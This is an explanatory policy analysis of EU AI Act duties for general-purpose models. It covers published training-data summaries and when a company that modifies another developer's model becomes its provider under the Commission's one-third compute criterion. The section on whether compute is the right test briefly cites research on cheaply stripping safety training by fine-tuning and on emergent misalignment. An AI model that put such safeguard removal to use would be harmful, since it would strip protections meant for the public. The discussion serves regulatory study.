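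The AI Accountability Lab counted 39 public summaries of training content on 7 August and judged that 20 more were missing (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). It left out models whose deadline is in 2027. The grading method comes from *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026). It scores each summary for qualities such as clarity, completeness and accessibility, then combines the scores into separate grades for transparency and usefulness, from A+ to F. Most summaries got about a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. No provider had named the specific websites it scraped, although the template asks for them.

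The count of missing summaries is less certain than the grades. The researchers had to search for the documents by hand and may have overlooked some. They also had to decide which releases were separate models, often without knowing how the developer had trained them.

Google published one summary for a family of models, while Anthropic and Mistral published separate summaries for models in the same family. The AI Accountability Lab found that the separate summaries often revealed important differences between the models, including their release dates on the EU market. It also believes that Google trained models in the same family in significantly different ways. If those differences would change the content of the summaries, Google cannot use a single summary under the Commission's notice.

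The lab's list has since grown to 80 summaries it found and 46 it judged missing, including 14 missing for Google models. In August the lab had found a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax, but the list now includes Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek. The lab also says, citing Euractiv, that the AI Office is investigating whether providers comply with the duty to publish summaries. OpenAI says on its help pages that it publishes them in accordance with the Act.

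OpenAI's GPT-5.6 series, which consists of Sol, Terra and Luna, is the most puzzling case. The AI Accountability Lab found a summary only for Luna, and its list still shows the other two summaries as missing. The lab's *GPT-5.6 Luna* (2026) records that OpenAI released Luna on 9 July and dated the summary 23 July, two weeks after it was due.

The lab suggested that Sol might not need its own summary if Luna was its base model. Luna seems unlikely to be the base model, because it is probably the smaller of the two. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* gives Luna's price as $6 per million output tokens, against $30 for Sol. The two could still come from the same pre-training run, or OpenAI could have distilled Luna from a larger model. OpenAI has not disclosed how it built them, though it described their training data together in a safety document for its August update.

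OpenAI may instead consider an earlier summary sufficient. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) applies to GPT-5.5 and all later releases in its lifecycle, and the *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) has the same wording. This follows the Commission's lifecycle rule, but readers cannot tell from it which releases OpenAI means.

OpenAI now plans to treat models like Luna and Sol as separate because both pose systemic risk. That is a poor reason under the Commission's rule, because two versions of one model can both pose systemic risk. But if a summary does cover Sol, OpenAI should have named Sol in it, because the Commission's notice requires a shared summary to name every model or version it covers.

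## When does changing someone else's model make you its provider?

Under paragraphs 60 to 71 of the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another developer's general-purpose model becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission uses compute as an indicator of such a change. A modifier probably becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

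The Act offers little basis for a numerical threshold. The EU AI Act's *Recital 109* (2024), like Recital 97, sets no minimum size for a modification, although it limits the modifier's duties to the change they made. The Commission took its principle from the Blue Guide, its handbook on EU product rules, under which a product may count as new after "important changes or overhauls" meant to alter its original performance, purpose or type.

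The modifier must also place the result on the EU market. In-house use can count as placing it on the market if that use is essential to a product or service for others, or affects people's rights in the EU. AFME asked the Commission to exclude models that one company supplies to another in the same group, but the final examples do not mention groups.

The Commission may regard the original provider as the modifier when a customer fine-tunes a model through the provider's interface. If it does, the one-third criterion does not apply.

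### An indicator or a rule?

The guidelines call the one-third threshold an "indicative criterion", but the European Commission says in its published questions and answers that modifiers become providers "specifically when" they exceed it. *General-purpose AI models*, a guide by the law firm CMS, gives an example in which the modifier both exceeds the threshold and materially changes the model.

The three versions differ in unusual cases. A modifier that used a tenth of the original compute could still be a provider under the guidelines if the model's capabilities had changed significantly, but not under the questions and answers. A modifier that used half the original compute but barely changed the model would be a provider under the questions and answers, but could contest this under the guidelines. The guidelines should prevail, because the Commission has said it will base enforcement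 on them.

### Working out a third

Suppose a developer trained a dense model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. This took about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, using the formula 6 × parameters × tokens. The threshold is a third of that, 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, which a modifier would reach by training the model on another 5 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning it on 1 billion tokens takes only 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP, one five-thousandth of the threshold.

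The number of parameters appears on both sides of this comparison and cancels out, so for a dense model the criterion is met if the modifier trained on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did. The Commission chose a relative threshold because a modifier would reach a fixed amount of compute with much less data on a large model than on a small one.

In its April 2025 draft, the AI Office had proposed a fixed limit for outsiders of 3 × 10^21 FLOP, the same as for developers' own updates. A modifier would have reached it after training the 70-billion-parameter model on about 7 billion tokens, or a 1-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens.

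The relative threshold makes less sense for copyright. The Commission justifies requiring a copyright policy and a training-content summary partly by saying that a modification above the threshold probably used a lot of data. But a modifier could train the 70-billion-parameter model on 4 trillion tokens of newly scraped text without having to publish a summary. If it instead modified a model originally trained on 2 trillion tokens, it would probably have to publish one after training on fewer than 700 billion.

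The one-third threshold is also less precise than it looks, because the Commission accepts compute estimates that are accurate to within 30%. If that margin applies to both the original training and the modification, a modifier that reports exactly a third could have used between about 18% and 62% of the original compute.

### When the original compute is unknown

Many developers do not disclose how much compute they used, as AFME pointed out in its response to the draft. The Commission addresses this with a fallback threshold for modifiers that cannot be expected to know the figure and cannot estimate it. The threshold is a third of 10^23 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^22) for an ordinary general-purpose model and a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) for a model with systemic risk.

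| Original model | Threshold if compute is known | Fallback threshold | Effect of not knowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 10^23 FLOP | 3.3 × 10^22 | 3.3 × 10^22 | None |
| Ordinary, 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 2.1 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^22 | 63 times stricter |
| Systemic risk, 5 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.7 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 5 times stricter |
| Systemic risk by designation, 4 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.3 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 2.5 times more lenient |

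The fallback is stricter whenever the original model's compute exceeded the base figure, as it did for nearly all these models. The exceptions are models that qualify despite using less compute, such as one the Commission has designated as having systemic risk.

When a developer keeps the size of its training run secret, its customers can therefore face a much lower threshold. A modifier of the 70-billion-parameter model could train it on nearly 5 trillion more tokens before reaching the threshold if it knew the size of the original run. If it could not estimate that size, it would reach the fallback threshold after about 79 billion tokens. Developers of open-weight models can avoid this problem by publishing the number of training tokens, since anyone with the weights can already count the parameters.

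### What the new provider has to do

The new provider of an ordinary model must document only its modification, and its copyright policy and training-content summary need to cover only the data it used for that modification. If it is based outside the EU, it must also appoint a representative there. Open-source exemptions can remove the documentation and representative duties, and Recital 109 calls for simpler ways for small companies to comply.

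The duties are much heavier if the original model had systemic risk. The Commission presumes that the modified model has high-impact capabilities too, so the modifier must evaluate it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks. The modifier must also notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the one-third threshold, or of learning that it will do so.

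In the draft, the AI Office explained that the modifier would have to reassess the systemic risk, using whatever information it had about the original. The Commission dropped that explanation from the final text but kept the full duties. In its questions and answers, the Commission tells modifiers that they only need to document the changes and the new training data, and doesn't mention the exception for systemic risk. A company that relied on this advice could seriously underestimate its duties.

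Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) warn in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* that modifiers may be unable to identify and reduce the risks they create if they lack access to the underlying model or information about it.

### The same training by two companies

Suppose the original developer and an outside company both train the 70-billion-parameter model on another 6 trillion tokens, each using about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The developer still has the same model and only has to update its existing documentation. The outside company has passed the threshold of 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, so it is probably the provider of a new model.

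When a change is small, the original developer is worse off than an outsider who makes the same change, because the outsider normally has no duties as a model provider. Microsoft had complained about this.

There is a good reason to treat the original developer and an outsider somewhat differently. The developer is already responsible for the model, so calling its update a new model would mostly add paperwork, while an outsider has no such responsibility unless the law makes it a provider. But this does not justify different deadlines, which the two probably have for models that were on the market before August 2025.

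According to *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (Endal, Vcric and colleagues, 2025), it is unclear what duties an outsider has when it substantially modifies one of these legacy models before the original developer's August 2027 deadline. *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act* (2025), an article by the law firm Simmons & Simmons that predates the final guidelines, suggested that the transitional rule might cover modified models.

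The final text makes it harder to argue that an outside modifier gets the later deadline, because that deadline is tied to the model's lifecycle, which includes only work by or for the original provider. An outside modifier that passes the threshold in 2026 places a different model on the market, so its duties probably begin at once. It can document its own modification without the original developer's documentation, but it may have to use the stricter fallback threshold if the developer has not disclosed its compute.

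### Small steps and the systemic-risk threshold

A modifier could release three versions of the 70-billion-parameter model in turn, using 10^24 FLOP for each. No single modification reaches the threshold of 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, but together they use 3 × 10^24. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the Commission does not specify whether to add successive modifications together, and advises modifiers to keep track of them.

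Adding the steps together is the better reading when one company does all the work, since it could otherwise avoid the threshold by splitting a large modification into parts. This is harder to justify when three unrelated companies each take one step, because training done by the others would make the last company a provider. If nobody adds the steps together, the model could receive additional training equal to nearly half the original amount without anyone becoming its new provider.

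A modification can also be too small to meet the one-third criterion but large enough to take a model over 10^25 FLOP. For example, a company might add 10^24 FLOP to a model trained with 9.5 × 10^24. The addition is about a tenth of the original compute, but it brings the total to 1.05 × 10^25. The modified model would be presumed to have high-impact capabilities under the Act, but the company would not become its provider under the one-third criterion.

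The AI Office had closed this gap in the draft by presuming that such modifiers were providers of a model with systemic risk if they knew, or should have known, how much compute the original had used. The AI Office reasoned that nobody would otherwise have assessed the modified model's systemic risks, since the original was below the threshold. The Commission left this rule out of the final text without explaining why.

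For a single modification, the gap is fairly narrow. A modifier that uses no more than a third of the original compute can take the total over 10^25 FLOP only if the original model used more than 7.5 × 10^24. A series of modifications, each within the one-third limit, could take a much smaller model over 10^25. The Commission could still treat a modifier within the gap as a provider if the model's systemic risk had changed significantly.

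### Changes that involve no training

Many businesses adapt a model without training it. Endal and colleagues, a group of compliance professionals, describe an IT company that built chatbots on OpenAI's GPT-4 and sold them under its own brand. The company only changed the model's instructions and connected it to customers' documents using retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). It was unsure whether this made it a model provider, but concluded that it did not because the changes were limited. Unique AI, a Swiss company that builds AI agents for banks and insurers, reached the same conclusion about its own platform.

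Hacker and Holweg argue in *The regulation of fine-tuning* that a company that puts its own name on a model becomes its provider, by analogy with the Act's rule for high-risk systems. In their example, a firm called Prompt Company would become a provider by offering its staff "PromptCompany-GPT", but could avoid this with an invented name such as "UnicornGPT". Orrick also says that selling a modified model under the licensee's name may shift responsibility.

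Changing only the label on someone else's model probably doesn't make a company its provider, because a provider must also have developed the model or had it developed.

### Who answers for smaller modifications?

Neither the Act nor the guidelines specify who, if anyone, must document an outsider's modification that falls below the threshold. Orrick infers that the original provider remains responsible, and recommends licence terms that require customers to report their modifications, submit to audits and cover resulting fines. An open-source developer that adopted such terms could lose its exemptions, which require a licence that lets people modify the model freely.

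Orrick's inference is probably wrong for models that anyone can download. Hacker and Holweg point out that the original provider often will not know about the fine-tuning, so imposing duties on that provider makes little sense. In addition, the Commission's lifecycle rule covers only work done by or for the provider. More likely, nobody has to document these changes.

*The Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, a legal analysis, lists fine-tuning along the value chain as one area where the scope of the rules may leave loopholes. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) attributes part of the uncertainty to the Act's definitions, which do not clearly separate a model from the software around it.

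### Is compute the right test?

Critics of the one-third criterion mostly object that a modification that uses little compute can still be dangerous. Williams and colleagues explain that a modifier can improve a model's capabilities or weaken its safeguards, sometimes without meaning to. For example, a modification could override the training that makes a model refuse to give advice on acquiring chemical weapons. Their sources include BadLlama, a paper on cheaply removing the safety training from Meta's Llama 2-Chat 13B. Hacker and Holweg add that even a little fine-tuning can cause "emergent misalignment", in which a model's behaviour changes markedly and unexpectedly.

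The Commission can reply that compute is only an indicator and that a significant change in systemic risk is enough to make the modifier a provider. This is legally reasonable, but modifiers have no method for measuring such a change, and the questions and answers suggest that they need not try. Removing safeguards also may not change systemic risk in the relevant sense. Safeguards do not exempt a model from the systemic-risk class, so a modifier could argue that the risk existed before the safeguards were removed.

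Another reply is that the original provider should prepare for foreseeable modifications. The Commission justifies the threshold partly by saying that providers of models with systemic risk cannot reasonably foresee the effects of modifications above it, which implies that they should consider the effects of smaller ones. Williams and colleagues also favour starting with upstream developers, who could add safeguards or restrict what others may change. They acknowledge that these developers cannot predict every modification and might become too restrictive. They would therefore add voluntary guidance, and targeted duties for modifiers who can still raise risk to an unacceptable level.

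Writing about the April draft, Hacker and Holweg propose keeping the compute threshold but adding "consequence scanning", a short, structured check of what could go wrong. A modifier would normally become a provider if it exceeded the threshold or the scan revealed major risks. Fine-tuning on well-curated industrial data would usually pass the scan, while fine-tuning on hate speech would not.

Their test addresses the main weakness of using compute as the criterion, but it would be less predictable and apply much more widely. It would cover RAG and written instructions, although they expect these to make someone a provider only rarely. A modifier would also become a provider if it fine-tuned a model on news reports and this could lead the model to make false accusations against real people. Many companies fine-tune on text about people, and each would have to judge whether the resulting risks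 were major.

Provider status would also do little about some of these harms, because Chapter V does not require the provider of a model without systemic risk to restore safeguards or prevent false accusations. A broader test would therefore be most useful for modifications to models with systemic risk.

Industry groups worried instead that a compute threshold would cover harmless modifications. BSA called the draft threshold arbitrary and wanted modifiers to become providers only if they significantly increased a model's core capabilities and risks. It gave the example of a company that adapts a model to filter emails. It also warned that a changing threshold would make planning difficult for small firms. AFME accepted compute as the best measure of how much a model has changed, but opposed making companies providers on that basis alone. It wanted to exclude fine-tuning for narrow, specialised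 tasks.

The Commission addressed much of this concern by raising the threshold and making it only an indicator. A firm that fine-tunes a model to filter emails will almost never use close to a third of the original model's training compute. If it did, and the resulting model could only filter emails, the model would no longer be general-purpose and the duties would not apply.

Endal and colleagues suggest two ways for businesses to handle the remaining uncertainty. A cautious business would document every modification, even when it may not have to. A more pragmatic one would act only if a modification exceeded the threshold or clearly changed the model's behaviour, generality or risks, but it might have to defend that decision later. For ordinary models the cautious approach seems sensible, since most businesses need records of their modifications anyway.

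In July 2025, the Commission described the criterion as primarily forward-looking. It expected few modifications to meet the criterion at first, and more as modifiers used more compute. Meeting it takes a lot of compute, but not more than a large company could manage. On the hardware assumptions in the Commission's annex, 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP would take about 1.2 million hours on one Nvidia H100 chip, or seven weeks on 1,000 of them. Fine-tuning the same model on 1 billion tokens would take a single chip about ten days.
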